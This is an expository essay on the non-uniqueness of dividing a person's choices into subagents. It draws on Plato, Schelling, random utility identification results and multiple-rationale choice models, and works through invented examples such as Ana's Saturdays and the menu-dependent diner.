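# Non-uniqueness in dividing a person's behavior into subagents

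## What it means to divide a person into parts

Economists, psychologists and philosophers sometimes model one person as a collection of parts. Each part, or subagent, has its own preferences or goals, and some rule determines what the person does based on them. These models are most useful when a single consistent set of preferences describes someone's behavior poorly, such as when a smoker resolves to quit but smokes anyway, or a shopper buys a different cereal each week for no apparent reason.

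The idea that a person has parts is at least as old as Plato's *Republic*, where Socrates considers a man who is thirsty and longs to drink, yet holds back. As Singpurwalla (2010) reconstructs the argument in *The Tripartite Theory of Motivation in Plato's Republic*, a thing without parts cannot do opposite things in the same respect at the same time. Desiring a drink and rejecting it are opposites, so a soul that does both at once must have more than one element. Socrates then adds cases of anger, such as that of Odysseus, who is furious at his disloyal maids but judges it wiser to wait, and arrives at three elements: reason, spirit and appetite.

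Even if a person's conflicts are evidence that she has parts, they may not determine which parts she has, because quite different sets of parts can produce the same refusals, relapses and changes of mind. If one set includes a part that wants rest and another does not, and both fit everything she has ever done, we cannot tell from her behavior whether any part of her wants rest.

### Behavior as data

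What an observer can learn about a person's parts depends on which behavior the observer has seen. The least informative data are single choices, such as taking cake when offered cake or fruit. A richer record covers many menus, where a menu is the set of options available on one occasion. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi (2026), in *Choice via Dual Ownership*, work mostly with choice functions, which list the option a person picks from every possible menu. Four options make eleven menus of two or more, and ten options make 1,013, so nobody ever collects the full list for a real person. The full list is still a useful idealization, because if two models agree on all of it, observing more choices of the same sort will not distinguish them.

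People do not always choose the same option from the same menu, and when they don't, the natural data are the frequencies of their choices. In *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, Masatlioglu and Vu (2025) start from the probability that a person chooses each option in each menu.

A person can also choose between menus. The economist Thomas Schelling gave an example in his Tanner Lectures, *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982). A traveler knows that he will watch the late movie if his hotel room has a television, so he asks for a room without one. He would pay extra to have the set disconnected. His request reveals that, some hours before the movie, he wanted not to watch it, which an observer could not learn just from seeing him watch it.

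Two models of a person are observationally equivalent when they predict exactly the same behavior in the data considered, so models that are equivalent on one type of data may differ on another. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of what econometricians mean when they say that data determine something, treats as knowable whatever one could learn from unlimited data of the type one has. Observing a man for a thousand more evenings in rooms with televisions would not show whether he is content to watch movies or wishes he could stop. Observing him book a hotel room might, if he could choose one without a television.

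### Parts and the rules that join them

A list of a person's parts doesn't predict behavior without a rule for how the parts decide together. The blog post *Why Subagents?* describes a customer who won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse, but will trade plain cheese for either and either for a pizza with both. The post models the customer as a committee of two. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and a trade goes through only if neither objects. If the same two members took turns deciding instead, the customer would swap pepperoni for mushroom and back again for as long as anyone offered the trade.

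A model also needs an aggregation rule, which turns the parts' preferences into one choice. A division (or decomposition) of a person is a set of parts together with such a rule. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi assign each menu to one of two preferences, which determines the choice. They also survey other people's models, including one in which a first self picks the menu and a second self chooses from it, and one in which a bargain between two selves with different rankings may select an option neither ranks first. In *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* (2022), the parts are voters, and the person selects whatever more than a fixed share of them endorse. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) is mainly about artificial networks, but its account of agents is meant to cover humans too. It represents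 each part by the probabilities that part gives to outcomes, raises these to a power that serves as the part's weight, and multiplies the results together.

As for the parts themselves, four kinds come up again and again:

- Drives are standing wants for some sort of thing. At ten in the evening, hunger favors cooking and tiredness favors bed.
- Successive selves differ by time. Someone puts the alarm clock across the room at night because tomorrow morning's self will want to switch it off.
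- Faculties exist side by side and differ in function. In a supermarket, habit reaches for the familiar jar while deliberation compares prices.
- Personas are characters that a person takes on in one setting and drops in another, like the strict manager who is a pushover at home.

Schelling's closest case to a persona is someone who is a warrior by day and a romantic at night. He mentions it only to exclude it, because the two moods do not conflict.

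One piece of behavior can fall under several of these headings. When a man will not get out of bed, perhaps a morning self has displaced the self who set the alarm, or perhaps his drive for sleep has outweighed his other drives. Schelling thinks most of us see him as the usual man with something missing, "just an incomplete one". Schelling claims only that people act as if two selves took turns in command, and he declines to say whether they really contain two selves, two faculties, or two centers of value.

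### Three ways for divisions to differ

Divisions can differ in which preferences they group into one part. A theorem of Bhardwaj and LiCalzi illustrates this. Suppose a person has two parts, each with a full ranking of the options, and the decision goes to the part whose favorite is higher in the other part's ranking. If there is a tie, the person is willing to take either favorite.

Ana, an invented example, can spend a free afternoon hiking alone, having a long lunch with friends, playing tennis with friends, or reading at home. She always chooses the hike or the lunch over tennis or reading. She is indifferent between the hike and the lunch, and between tennis and reading. At least two divisions into subagents fit this behavior.

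| Division | Part | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| By energy | Active | hike, lunch, tennis, book |
| By energy | Restful | lunch, hike, book, tennis |
| By company | Solitary | hike, lunch, book, tennis |
| By company | Sociable | lunch, hike, tennis, book |

The two divisions make the same predictions on all eleven menus. Ana's choices show that both of her parts rank the hike and the lunch above the book and the tennis, but not whether the part that prefers the lunch to the hike also prefers the book to the tennis. Under this rule, if the options fall into *m* tiers of two or more options each, and the parts disagree only within tiers, then 2^(*m*−1) pairs of rankings fit the choices equally well. Ana has two tiers, so two pairs fit her choices, while someone with ten tiers would have 512.

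Other rules allow fewer ways to divide the person. If one part decides every choice between two options, an observer can infer that part's ranking from those choices, and only the other part's ranking may remain partly undetermined.

A person's behavior can set a minimum number of parts without setting a maximum. The pizza customer needs at least two committee members, because a single member with a ranking of the pizzas could not refuse the trade in both directions. A third member who simply likes more toppings would approve every trade that the other two approve, so its veto would never make a difference. Lee and colleagues prove a stronger result for their own rule. Any agent that gives every outcome some chance of happening can be split into any number of parts from two upward, all different from one another and from the whole.

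The number of parts Plato gives the soul also varies. Book IV of the *Republic* divides it into three, while the arguments of Book X require only two. Some commentators doubt that spirit is a single part, since Plato attributes to it blind anger, support for reason and love of honor.

**Kind.** Suppose the number of parts and their preferences are no longer in dispute. People can still disagree about what a part is. In Masatlioglu and Vu's model a deliberate system takes control with probability α and picks the best option by its own ranking. The rest of the time an automatic system picks at random, with chances proportional to a weight *w* that stands for how attractive or salient each option is. The probability of choosing option *x* from menu *S* is

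ρ(*x*, *S*) = (1 − α) · *w*(*x*) / (sum of *w* over *S*) + α · [1 if *x* ranks best in *S*, otherwise 0].

Suppose Ben's deliberate system is in control half the time and prefers an apple to chips, while in his other system the chips have three times the apple's weight. He then takes the apple with probability 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5, or 62.5 percent of the time. Masatlioglu and Vu prove that, if the formula is right, choice frequencies from menus of two and three options are enough to recover α, the ranking and the weights uniquely.

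They then offer other readings of the same formula. Ben may remember what he likes best half the time and choose haphazardly when his memory fails. Someone may have recommended the apple, and he may follow the advice half the time. Or he may have two selves, one of which likes a mixture. The numbers are the same under all these readings, but choosing the chips is a lapse if his memory failed, whereas part of him wanted them if he has two selves. This difference matters to a friend deciding whether to hide the chips.

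Readers of Plato have a similar dispute. Some take the elements of the soul to be little agents with their own aims and reasoning. Critics reply that such an agent could be in conflict with itself, so it would need parts of its own, and those parts would need parts. Singpurwalla suggests that the elements are distinct sources of judgment, one based on reasoning and the other on how things appear.

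### Relabeling and rivalry

Some divisions differ only in how they label the parts. If one economist calls Ana's active part number 1 and another calls it number 2, they agree about Ana, and Bhardwaj and LiCalzi don't count such renumberings as separate divisions. In *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination*, Frost-Arnold and Magnus (2010) discuss the general problem in philosophy of science, where two theories seem to compete and no evidence favors either. One reply is that the two are a single theory in different words, like a theory in French and its German translation, or the same measurements in metric and imperial units.

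Someone could say that Ana's two divisions are really one description, but Frost-Arnold and Magnus argue that, outside trivial cases, this reply means giving up something the theories seemed to be about. Einstein could treat "the magnet moves" and "the conductor moves" as one description only because he gave up absolute motion. Doing the same for Ana means giving up the parts and regarding "active" and "sociable" as convenient summaries of a list of choices. This position is respectable, and it is compatible with the theorems of Lee and colleagues, which do not require the components to match any identifiable mechanism. But someone who takes it can no longer ask what Ana's restful part would like. New evidence could also undermine the position. Frost-Arnold and Magnus imagine an undetectable dragon in a garage, which seems superfluous until someone invents an instrument that detects dragons.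 Some new kind of evidence might likewise distinguish an active part from a sociable one.

Two divisions that fit the same data are rivals, rather than rewordings of each other, if they imply different answers about what a part wants or what would be good for the person. Whether the rivalry matters in practice depends on what one is trying to do for the person. A friend who plans Ana's afternoons and only wants to match her choices doesn't need a view about her parts. The friend picks the hike or the lunch if possible, and otherwise the tennis or the book.

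Suppose the friend wants to be fair to Ana's parts. Ana hiked last Saturday, so the part that preferred lunch lost out, and today only the tennis and the book are available. If the friend divides Ana by energy, her restful part lost out, and the fair choice is the book. If the friend divides her by company, the part that lost out was her sociable one, which would rather play tennis. The friend couldn't work out which activity is fair from any choice she could make from these menus. A friend who had decided to favor one part outright would have the same problem.

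What benefits an agent as a whole does not always benefit each of its parts. Lee and colleagues construct cases in which an agent gains by joining a group while one of the agent's parts loses.

Schelling recognized the helper's problem. He opens with a scene from an early film of *Moby Dick* in which three sailors hold Captain Ahab down, against his pleas, so that the ship's blacksmith can cauterize the stump of his leg. Almost nobody thinks they should have let him go. Schelling finds many everyday cases just as easy, but he hesitates over others, such as suicide or a daughter starving herself to be thin. He even doubts his easy verdict against the man in bed, because "I write only when I am awake", so the self that might prefer bed never gets to argue its side.

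Different ways of dividing a person into parts can fit her behavior equally well, so anyone who serves one part, or weighs one part against another, needs a reason to prefer one division over the others. Her choices may not provide that reason, especially when nobody knows how rational she is, because an apparent preference may be a mistake. Other proposed grounds include simplicity, evidence from the brain and her own considered view of herself. It remains an open question whether any division is privileged and, if so, on what grounds.

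## A person whose choices vary from day to day

Someone who orders coffee on half of all mornings and tea on the other half does not seem to have one fixed ranking of the two. The random utility model, which goes back to Block and Marschak in 1959, describes her with several rankings. On each occasion one ranking applies, and she picks the available option that is highest in it. An observer cannot see which ranking applies, only how often she picks each option from each menu.

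Each ranking that is ever in charge is a part, and the aggregation rule is taking turns at random. If μ(≻) is the share of occasions on which the ranking ≻ is in charge, the frequency with which she picks option *x* from menu *A* is

ρ(*x*, *A*) = sum of μ(≻) over all rankings ≻ that place *x* above everything else in *A*.

The formula can also describe a population, with μ as the share of people who hold each ranking. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2026) describes both interpretations. Since the mathematics is the same, a theorem about a population also applies to one person whose rankings change with their mood.

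### Ana's Saturdays

Suppose Ana's two parts now take turns at random, each in charge on half of her Saturdays. Her options are the hike (*a*), the lunch (*b*), tennis (*c*) and the book (*d*). If we divide her by energy, her active part ranks them *a, b, c, d* and her restful part ranks them *b, a, d, c*. If we divide her by company, her solitary part ranks them *a, b, d, c* and her sociable part ranks them *b, a, c, d*. Fishburn used these two pairs of rankings in 1998 to show that the same choice frequencies can come from different sets of rankings.

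| Menus | By energy | By company | Frequencies under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| {*a, b*}, {*a, b, c*}, {*a, b, d*}, {*a, b, c, d*} | Active picks *a*, restful picks *b* | Solitary picks *a*, sociable picks *b* | Half *a*, half *b* |
| {*a, c*}, {*a, d*}, {*a, c, d*} | Both pick *a* | Both pick *a* | Always *a* |
| {*b, c*}, {*b, d*}, {*b, c, d*} | Both pick *b* | Both pick *b* | Always *b* |
| {*c, d*} | Active picks *c*, restful picks *d* | Solitary picks *d*, sociable picks *c* | Half *c*, half *d* |

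Dividing Ana by energy and dividing her by company give the same choice frequencies on all eleven menus, so watching her for more Saturdays would not help us choose between them. Yet the part of her that prefers the hike to the lunch also prefers tennis to reading if we divide her by energy, and reading to tennis if we divide her by company.

Blends of the two divisions also fit the person's choices. In one blend, each of the four parts is in charge on a quarter of Saturdays, so the choices don't determine the number of parts either. Caradonna and Turansick (2026), in *Identification in Stochastic Choice*, work out how wide the range of possible shares can be, using the same four rankings for voters who compare transport policies. In their town, a quarter of voters rank the policies *a, b, c, d*, a quarter rank them *b, a, d, c*, three eighths, the suburban commuters, rank them *a, b, d,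 c*, and one eighth rank them *b, a, c, d*. Straw polls on every possible menu would give the same results if the commuters' share were anything from one quarter to five eighths. The results stay the same when equal shares of voters leave each of the first two groups and are added equally to the last two, or the reverse, which can continue until a group runs out.

The frequencies stay the same because each choice depends on at most half of Ana's ranking. When her menu includes the hike or the lunch, her ranking of tennis and the book doesn't affect what she picks. When it includes neither, her choice depends only on how she ranks tennis and the book. The frequencies therefore can't show which preference in the upper half goes with which preference in the lower half.

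Caradonna and Turansick prove that all the ambiguity in random utility comes from one kind of swap. When two rankings agree on which *k* options are best, swapping their lower portions produces a new pair of rankings. Moving equal weight from the old pair to the new pair leaves every frequency the same. Any two divisions with the same frequencies are connected by a finite series of these swaps. An analyst can use this result to calculate the smallest and largest share of occasions on which a given part could be in charge.

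### When frequencies are enough

Frequencies do determine how often a given set of options, and no others, ranks above a given option, by a theorem that Falmagne published in 1978. For example, we can calculate how often tennis comes third, behind the hike and the lunch. It is how often Ana picks tennis over the book, minus how often she picks tennis when the hike is added, minus how often she picks it when the lunch is added instead, plus how often she picks it from all four. The answer is 1/2 − 0 − 0 + 0, or half the time.

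*Identification in the Random Utility Model* (Turansick, 2021) uses these quantities to establish when only one division fits. Each ranking corresponds to a route that starts at the full set of options and drops the best remaining option at every step. Falmagne's quantities are like traffic counts for each step. Half of Ana's traffic reaches {*c, d*} by dropping the hike and then the lunch, and half by dropping them in the opposite order. Half then leaves by dropping tennis, and half by dropping the book. The counts don't show how the traffic from each arrival route splits between these two steps, so more than one division fits.

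Turansick proves that the division is not unique exactly when two of its rankings have the same set of best options but disagree about both the order within that set and the order of the remaining options. This can't happen with three options or fewer. With four or more, it always happens if every possible ranking sometimes determines the person's choice.

The Luce and logit models, which are common in applied work, make the chance of picking an option proportional to a weight. In Masatlioglu and Vu's model, Ben's automatic system picks snacks this way. An observer can recover the weights, but if he treats the automatic system as a collection of momentary cravings, each with its own ranking of the snacks, more than one collection fits those weights when there are four or more snacks.

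By Turansick's test, a person whose two parts rank the options in exactly opposite orders can be divided in only one way, because the parts' sets of top options never match until every option is included. Ana is harder to divide because both her parts rank the hike and the lunch as their top two options.

Turansick proves that if complete data on a person's choices fit more than one answer to how often each part is in charge, they also fit more than one list of parts. An observer with complete data therefore cannot identify which parts exist without also identifying how often each is in charge.

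### Two questions on the same morning

Richer data can distinguish the two ways of dividing Ana. Suppose that every Saturday morning, before she knows what will be available, Ana names what she would choose from {*a, b*} and from {*c, d*}. If her parts are active and restful, she answers "hike and tennis" half the time and "lunch and book" half the time. If they are solitary and sociable, she answers "hike and book" or "lunch and tennis". Each division rules out the answers that the other predicts.

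The same remedy works in general. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2020) shows that the joint frequencies of choices across any number of menus determine the distribution of rankings, whatever rankings one allows. Lin considers it far-fetched to assume that anyone observes all these frequencies, but a few menus are sometimes enough.

Researchers can collect joint data on a population by asking every voter two questions. *Correlated choice* (Chambers, Masatlioglu and Turansick, 2024) studies joint choices by several agents, and by a single agent across goods or time periods. With a single person, though, it matters whether the same ranking determines both answers. If Ana's mood changes between the two questions, her answers no longer show which preferences belong together. Pairing this Saturday's choice with last Saturday's would be useless if a new ranking were drawn at random each week.

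Joint answers can also be ambiguous. If Ana gave each of the four possible pairs of answers a quarter of the time, she might have four parts. Or she might have no parts, be indifferent between the two options in each question, and toss a separate coin for each. Asking her the same question twice on one morning could help tell these apart, since a part following its ranking would give the same answer both times, while a second coin toss might give a different one. But she might also repeat her first answer just to be consistent.

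### Assumptions about each part

Restricting what the parts can be like can also make the division unique. Gul and Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that ordinary choice frequencies are enough to determine the division when the options are lotteries and every part maximizes expected utility. Such a part assigns a utility to each prize and values a lottery at the average of these utilities, weighted by the prizes' probabilities.

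Ana's case can illustrate Lin's explanation of the result. Suppose a coin toss decides whether she chooses from {*a, b*} or from {*c, d*}, and she picks one of the four possible plans beforehand, such as "hike if heads, tennis if tails". If she maximizes expected utility, her preference on heads doesn't depend on what she would get on tails, so her best plan combines her favorite from each menu. One choice from an ordinary menu of four plans therefore reveals both preferences at once, and how often she picks each plan gives the missing joint frequencies.

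For prizes of money, Lin's 2026 paper has a short proof that takes another route. Set the utility of the smallest prize at 0 and that of the largest at 1. The part in charge is then just a list of utilities *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ for the prizes in between. Offer the person a fixed lottery or a slightly altered version of it. She keeps the original with the probability that

*r*₁*u*₁ + … + *r*ₙ*u*ₙ < *t*,

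where the *r*'s and *t* depend on the alteration. By trying every alteration, the observer learns how each weighted sum of the utilities is distributed. A theorem of Cramér and Wold then gives the joint distribution of the utilities, which is the division.

But people often violate expected utility theory. In the Allais paradox, changing something that two lotteries have in common can reverse people's preference between them. Lin therefore tries several models that allow this behavior but still assume that every part prefers a lottery that shifts probability toward larger prizes.

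| Model of each part | What the model requires | Do frequencies determine the division? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | A lottery's value is its average utility | Yes |
| Disappointment aversion | One extra number adjusts how prizes above the lottery's overall value count | Yes |
| Weighted expected utility | Each prize has a utility and a weight that adjusts the influence of its probability | With three prizes, yes; with four or more, no |
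| Betweenness | A mixture of two lotteries ranks between them | No |

The counterexample for betweenness is a geometric version of Fishburn's. With three prizes, every lottery is a point in a triangle, and lines connect the lotteries that a part likes equally. Lin takes two parts that share the line through the middle prize and swaps their lines below it. The two new parts produce the same choice frequencies as the old ones.

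Weighted expected utility rules out this swap. Under this model, all of a part's lines would meet at one point outside the triangle if extended, whereas the upper lines of each swapped part meet at one point and its lower lines at another. With three prizes, this restriction is enough to make the division unique. With four or more, it isn't, because Lin finds a different way to change the distribution of parts without changing any frequency.

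### Discovered or imposed

At least one of these restrictions, expected utility, can be tested against the person's choices. If the choice frequencies violate the axioms of random expected utility, some part does not maximize expected utility.

Passing the test proves less than failing it. Lin constructs a case in which choice frequencies fit random expected utility perfectly, although none of the rankings the person chooses by conforms to expected utility, because the rankings' departures from it cancel out. This example drops the assumption that parts prefer better prizes. Joint choices could reveal the difference, because the person's choices on a single occasion would sometimes violate expected utility.

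Other restrictions don't rule out any frequencies that random utility allows. One is in *Branching-independent random utility model* (Suleymanov, 2024), which requires that, once we know which options are in the top *k*, knowing their order doesn't help us predict the order of the rest. Whenever random utility fits the data, exactly one division meets this requirement. For Ana it is the division into four parts with equal shares, not the division by energy or the one by company. Ana's frequencies therefore can't be evidence that the requirement is true of her, since any frequencies that fit random utility would also fit it.

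Apesteguia, Ballester and Lu introduced another approach in 2017. It puts the options in an order and requires that the parts can also be ordered, so that if one part prefers an earlier option to a later one, every part after it has the same preference. Turansick shows that the order *a, b, c, d* selects the first of Fishburn's divisions, and *a, b, d, c* selects the second.

If we order Ana's options by distance from home, the hike is farthest, then the restaurant, the tennis court, and her armchair, and we divide her by energy. If we order them by how long they take, and she reads for longer than she plays tennis, we divide her by company. Neither distance nor duration seems a good reason to believe in one set of parts over the other. Some frequencies that fit random utility have no division of this kind. Caradonna and Turansick offer a generalization that always yields exactly one division,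 but it too depends on the order of the options.

An analyst could instead fix a list of permissible rankings in advance. *The limits of identification in discrete choice*, by Chambers and Turansick, proves that a list that guarantees uniqueness can contain at most (*n* − 2)2^(*n*−1) + 2 rankings of *n* options. That is 18 of the 24 possible rankings of four options, 50 of the 120 rankings of five, and 1,794 of the 362,880 rankings of nine. The analyst would need a strong reason to exclude more than 99 percent of the ways a person could rank nine things. Wanting a unique answer is not such a reason, although Lin observes that a modeler may choose a class of preferences because it gives one.

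Turansick's condition is different because it applies to the person's own choice frequencies. If they satisfy it, and random utility is the right model, then we have learned from her choices that the division is unique. The coffee and tea drinker's frequencies satisfy it because she has only two options. Random utility divides her into one part that prefers coffee and one that prefers tea, each choosing on half of her mornings. But someone who liked both drinks equally and tossed a coin every morning would have the same choice frequencies.

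## A diner whose choice depends on the menu

The coffee and tea drinker changes her order even when her options stay the same. Other people always make the same choice from the same options, yet no single ranking fits all their choices. The standard example is a diner in Luce and Raiffa's textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957), who orders chicken when the restaurant has only steak and chicken, but orders steak when it also has frog's legs.

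His first order puts chicken above steak and his second puts steak above chicken, so one ranking cannot explain both. He violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that a person who picks something from a menu must also pick it from every smaller menu that still includes it.

*Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) explains the diner's choices with two rankings. He uses one when frog's legs are on the menu and the other when they are not. Each ranking is a part, and the aggregation rule assigns one part to each menu.

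### Five pairs of rankings

If we also learn that the diner picks chicken over frog's legs and steak over frog's legs, we know his choice from every menu, since three dishes make only four menus of two or more. The part in charge of the full menu must rank steak first, and the other part must rank chicken above steak, so we can call them the steak part and the chicken part.

The diner's choices don't settle how the steak part ranks the other two dishes. If the steak part is in charge whenever frog's legs are available, it picked the chicken over the frog's legs, so its ranking is steak, chicken, frog's legs. But the chicken part may take over when there is no steak. Then the steak part never has to choose between chicken and frog's legs, and its ranking could just as well be steak, frog's legs, chicken.

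| Steak part | Chicken part | Who can be in charge of {chicken, frog} |
|---|---|---|
| steak, chicken, frog | chicken, steak, frog | Either |
| steak, chicken, frog | chicken, frog, steak | Either |
| steak, chicken, frog | frog, chicken, steak | Steak part |
| steak, frog, chicken | chicken, steak, frog | Chicken part |
| steak, frog, chicken | chicken, frog, steak | Chicken part |

All five pairs fit all four choices. If a host has run out of steak and wants to please the steak part, three of the pairs imply that the host should serve chicken, and the other two imply frog's legs. In the third pair, the chicken part likes frog's legs best, although the diner never orders them.

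### Enough parts for any behavior

If any part can be in charge of any menu, *N* rankings are enough for *N* options, because each option can be at the top of one ranking, which then explains every choice of that option. Kalai and colleagues prove that *N* − 1 are always enough.

For any option *b* that the person does not pick from the full menu, we can write *N* − 1 rankings, each with a different one of the other options first and *b* second. When the person picks something other than *b*, the ranking that starts with his pick explains the choice. When he picks *b*, the menu must lack some other option *x*, because he doesn't pick *b* from the full menu. The ranking that starts with *x* explains this choice, since *b* is the best option left.

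If *b* is the chicken, this recipe gives the diner the third pair in the table, including the part that loves frog's legs. The recipe works for any behavior, so no behavior could be evidence against a person having *N* − 1 such parts. *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* describes the model as untestable for this reason.

Almost all choice functions need the full *N* − 1 rankings. Suppose that *N* − 2 are enough. Kalai and colleagues show that the rankings can then all have different top options, so two options are not at the top of any ranking. Call them *a* and *b* so that at most half of the rankings place *a* above *b*. Take any menu that includes *a*, *b* and the top options of the rankings that place *a* above *b*. The person can't pick *a* from it, because every ranking places either its own top option or *b* higher. With 20 options there are at least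 512 such menus, and someone who picked at random would almost certainly pick *a* from at least one of them. By this argument, fewer than 0.2 percent of all choice functions on 20 options need 18 rankings or fewer.

Real people don't choose at random, so if someone's choices among 20 options fit two rankings, they follow a definite pattern. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose using the smallest number of rankings that fits, and they consider the explanation less meaningful the larger that number is. Finding that number can be hard. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi cite two proofs that explaining choices with several rankings is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

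### What the smallest number measures

The smallest number of rankings that can explain a person's choices need not match the number of motives he has. Kalai and colleagues describe someone who acts as morally as possible unless this would hurt him too much, and then he does what is best for himself. Suppose he can spend a bonus on a $50 donation or a nice dinner, and he donates. If a $1,000 donation is also possible, it becomes the most moral option, but it would hurt him too much, so he buys the dinner. Explaining these choices takes two rankings, as we would expect for someone with two motives.

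His "twin" also has two motives. The twin picks the most moral option as long as it is moral enough, and otherwise picks the one he enjoys most. A single ranking reproduces all his choices, so someone who counted his parts by this method would find only one. The ranking lists the sufficiently moral options first, from most to least moral, and then the others, from most to least enjoyable.

The number of subagents can also come out too high. Amartya Sen describes a tea party guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. Explaining the choices of a person who always picks the second-best of *N* options takes log₂ *N* rankings, rounded up, which is two for four slices and ten for a thousand. With four slices numbered from largest to smallest, the construction of Kalai and colleagues gives one part that ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3 and another that ranks them 3, 4, 1, 2. Together these parts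 explain every choice, but it is hard to believe that either exists. The guest more plausibly has an appetite for cake and a wish not to look greedy.

A voter who always picks the median candidate on a left-right scale needs even more rankings to explain his choices, over 40 if there are 100 possible candidates. Kalai and colleagues suggest that two exactly opposed rankings might explain his choices better if he balanced them every time instead of following only one. So the number of parts depends on the rule assumed for combining them, and someone who counts dozens of parts may just have assumed the wrong rule.

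**Mistakes.** A person with one ranking who occasionally slips will seem to have extra parts. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, proposes minimizing

*k* + λ · (number of choices that *k* rankings leave unexplained),

where *k* is the number of rankings and a larger λ makes unexplained choices more costly. An observer adds a ranking only if it explains at least 1/λ more choices. Liang applies this to data from Crawford and Pendakur on the milk purchases of 500 Danish households, treating each household as one choice. One ranking leaves 179 households unexplained, two leave 79, and five explain all of them, but the fifth accounts for only eight. When λ is set by the assumed rate of mistakes, the method finds five rankings if the rate is below 1.6 percent, three if it is 5 percent, and one if it is above 20 percent. The same arithmetic would apply to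 500 choices by one person.

Even if we knew how many rankings a person has, we still would not know which ones they are. Liang proves this for three or more rankings, even if we could see every choice that each part would make from every menu, but not which part made it. Some other set of rankings, no larger than the true one, would always explain the same choices. Two rankings can be identified only if the best option in each is the worst in the other. The last pair in the diner's table meets this condition, but to identify it we would need to see choices that he never makes, such as frog's legs over chicken.

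We may not need to divide the diner into two parts. Luce and Raiffa's explanation is that a restaurant serving frog's legs is probably a good one, and he trusts a good restaurant to cook a steak. If we describe the dishes more fully, he may have a single ranking: steak from a good kitchen, then chicken, then steak from a poor kitchen. We could test this by telling him how good the kitchen is before he sees the menu. If the frog's legs matter only as a clue to the kitchen's quality, they should then stop affecting his order.

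Kalai and colleagues agree with Sen that an analyst who knows of a missing motive should add it to the description of the options, even if a few rankings would fit the choices without it. They intend their method mainly for cases where only the choices are known. They also concede that the diner's two rankings are appealing partly because it is easy to say when each applies, which a count of rankings doesn't capture.

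### When the rule is known

Perhaps these models fit everything because they let the analyst put any part in charge of any menu. An analyst could instead choose a rule for combining the parts' preferences in advance. Suppose the diner has one part that cares about taste and another that cares about price, and both count at every meal. Taste gives steak a score of 10, chicken 7 and frog's legs 4. The prices are $24, $20 and $60. On each menu, each part gives one point to its favorite dish, none to its least favorite, and a proportional fraction of a point to any dish in between. The price part's points are multiplied by 1.2, and the diner orders the dish with the highest total.

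| Menu | Steak | Chicken | Frog's legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steak, chicken | 1 | 1.2 | |
| Steak, chicken, frog's legs | 2.08 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Chicken, frog's legs | | 2.2 | 0 |
| Steak, frog's legs | 2.2 | | 0 |

This invented rule produces all four of the diner's choices. The $4 difference between steak and chicken matters less next to a $60 dish. The two parts have the same rankings as the first pair in the earlier table, but here both influence every choice. To make up for the times the price part was overruled, the diner's friends would need to know which rule was right.

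Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, study menu-dependent rules for combining the parts' utilities. They find that even a fully specified rule typically has no testable implications unless the analyst also limits the number of parts. An early draft, *Revealed Conflicting Preferences* (2008), states that every rule in the class it covers can reproduce any choice function using finitely many parts.

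The number of parts needed depends on how often the person violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (Ambrus and Rozen, 2008), another version of the work, summarizes its result as at most five "reasons" for every "mistake", where a reason is a part's utility function and a mistake is a violation of independence. This limit holds for all but exceptional cases, under an extra assumption about how the rule responds when utilities are rescaled. The diner makes one mistake, so a handful of parts is enough for him. Someone who makes ten needs about fifty at most, and may need far fewer.

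An analyst who adds a few parts whenever a person does something odd will therefore never be refuted, even if he committed to a rule beforehand. Ambrus and Rozen conclude that researchers need reliable information about the number of selves. This is easy to get for a couple buying a sofa, but the number of selves in one person is part of what is in dispute.

### Choosing from a shortlist

Behavior can refute the model if it is limited to two parts and one rule. In the rational shortlist method, which Manzini and Mariotti introduced in 2007, a person applies two sets of comparisons in turn. The person uses the first to eliminate every option that ranks below another on the menu, and the second to choose one of those that remain. Manzini and Mariotti call each set a rationale, and a rationale may leave some pairs of options unranked.

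The diner cannot be choosing this way. He takes chicken over steak when they are the only two dishes, so he could end up with steak from the full menu only if steak or frog's legs eliminated the chicken in the first round. But he chooses chicken when either one is the only alternative, so neither can eliminate it.

Conversely, Bhardwaj and LiCalzi construct a shortlist chooser whose picks two rankings cannot explain if only one ranking applies to each menu. She picks *x*₁ from a menu of *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, then *x*₂ when *e* is added, and *x*₃ when *d* is added as well. All three of her picks were available every time, so no ranking can explain more than one of them. She has two parts if she uses a shortlist, but at least three if her parts take charge of different menus.

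When one shortlist fits, several others usually fit too. Suppose Dan picks a comedy over a thriller, the thriller over a documentary, the documentary over the comedy, and the comedy when all three are available. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (Akgün and Gerasimou, 2026) analyzes this pattern with three models. In two of them, Dan has a single ranking but doesn't notice every option.

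| Model | One version that fits Dan | Ranking in that version |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlist | The thriller eliminates the documentary before he ranks what is left | documentary, comedy, thriller |
| Limited attention | He misses the comedy when the only alternative is the documentary, and he misses the documentary when all three are available | comedy, thriller, documentary |
| Overwhelming choice | He misses the thriller when the comedy is the only alternative, and he notices only the comedy when all three are available | thriller, documentary, comedy |

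Each film comes first in one of the three rankings. These are only examples, since 12 shortlists, 11 versions of limited attention and 6 versions of overwhelming choice fit the same four choices.

Dutta and Horan (2013), in *Inferring Rationales from Choice*, show how to work out what all the shortlists that fit a person's choices have in common. Dan picks the documentary over the comedy when they are the only two options, but switches to the comedy when the thriller is added. Only the thriller could have eliminated the documentary, so it must do so in the first round. The documentary can't eliminate the comedy in the first round, because then the comedy would never win from the full menu. The documentary must therefore beat the comedy in the second round.

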